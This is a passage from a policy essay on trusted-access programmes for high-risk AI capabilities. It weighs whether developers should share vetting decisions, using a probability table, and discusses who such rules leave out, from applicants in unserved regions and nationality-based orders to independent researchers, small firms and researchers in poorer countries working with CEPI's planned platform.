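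From 2027, international sports federations will normally have to accept exemptions granted by national anti-doping agencies. Requiring AI developers to accept each other's exemptions would save paperwork, but it would also change who gets access. Suppose two developers each approve 10% of malicious applicants and refuse 5% of honest ones, and their mistakes are independent.

| System | Chance that a malicious applicant gets into at least one program | Chance that a malicious applicant gets into both | Chance that both shut out an honest applicant |
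|---|---|---|---|
| Separate decisions | 19% | 1% | 0.25% |
| One shared decision | 10% | 10% | 5% |

If two developers share a decision, an applicant who lies gets only one chance, but gains access to both programs if the lie works. A wrong refusal is also 20 times as likely to leave an honest applicant without access to either program as it would be if the developers decided separately. In practice the difference would be smaller, because two developers looking at the same documents would tend to make the same mistakes.

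Developers would do better to share facts but make their own decisions. A trusted body could confirm a tester's identity, employer and certification, and each developer would then decide what access those facts justify for its own model. The tester would prove the facts once, and one company's refusal would not automatically bind the others. If companies did share refusals, they would need a way to correct them, because a false suspicion at one company could lead the others to refuse the same person.

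### Who gets left out?

Every group that the current rules disadvantage has a reasonable complaint, and a security argument supports each restriction. So the question is whether a narrower rule would provide most of the same protection.

Some people can't apply because of where they live. OpenAI doesn't offer Daybreak in every region, and its current identity checks don't allow it to approve accounts elsewhere. Its caution makes sense if it can't verify local documents or if a government could force local firms to hand over their access. But companies in those regions still have to defend their systems. A national incident response team that already works with foreign counterparts could vouch for some of them, and a developer could start by offering them the Defense tier.

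The June order excluded people by citizenship. The security concern is that a foreign government might pressure or recruit its citizens. But the order treated a Canadian engineer at Anthropic the same as a Russian intelligence officer, and would have let an American criminal keep using Fable 5. The Select Agent Program is much narrower, since it bars citizens of countries that the United States lists as sponsors of terrorism. Broad nationality rules also force companies to collect more personal information. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* advises developers and their customers to consider whether they need controls to check users' nationality.

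Individuals generally can't apply for the higher cyber tiers, probably because they have no separate administrator to oversee them. A university or bug bounty platform could oversee independent researchers. It would provide the devices and monitor their use, and it could lose its own approval if it was careless. This would cost the university or platform money, so it would probably help established researchers more than beginners.

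Unpublished rules are especially hard on small companies, which have to rely on published ones, while large companies can send staff to Washington to ask what officials want. Stan (2026) reports in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* that a left-right coalition wants the White House framework published, and that open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. Officials could limit the number of partners, since fewer are easier to monitor, and still publish how to compete for the places.

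Researchers in poorer countries may have the strongest complaint, because they often work closest to the outbreaks that AI could help stop. The Coalition for Epidemic Preparedness Innovations (CEPI) is designing the Pandemic Preparedness Engine, an AI platform meant to speed up vaccine development. Users who want riskier capabilities will have to pass stricter checks. In March 2026, CEPI and the World Health Organization's regional office for Africa held a workshop in Nairobi on such tools. Carter and Olsen report in *Biosecurity-by-Design for CEPI’s Pandemic Preparedness Engine* that participants wanted decisions about trusted users to depend on context and to be overseen by representative, transparent bodies.

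CEPI also wants clear, objective criteria set in advance, which can conflict with attention to context. If the criteria require a certificate that a country doesn't issue, applying them equally excludes everyone there. But reviewers who can waive any requirement may do favors for well-connected applicants. Reviewers could satisfy both aims by asking the same questions everywhere and accepting different evidence. A laboratory in Kenya and one in Boston would both have to show that they exist, do relevant research and control who uses the tool. The Boston laboratory might submit a grant and a biosafety approval, while the Kenyan one might rely on confirmation from its health ministry and a visit from a regional reviewer.

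The security objection is that unfamiliar institutions are harder to check and may have weaker protection against stolen accounts. That is a good reason to keep the most sensitive data in a secure research environment, but a weaker one for refusing these institutions altogether. RUSI warns that countries shut out of American models will rely more on open ones, and notes that Singapore's national program already builds on Qwen, a family of models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Developers can't assign an access tier to a researcher who downloads an open model, or monitor what she does with it.
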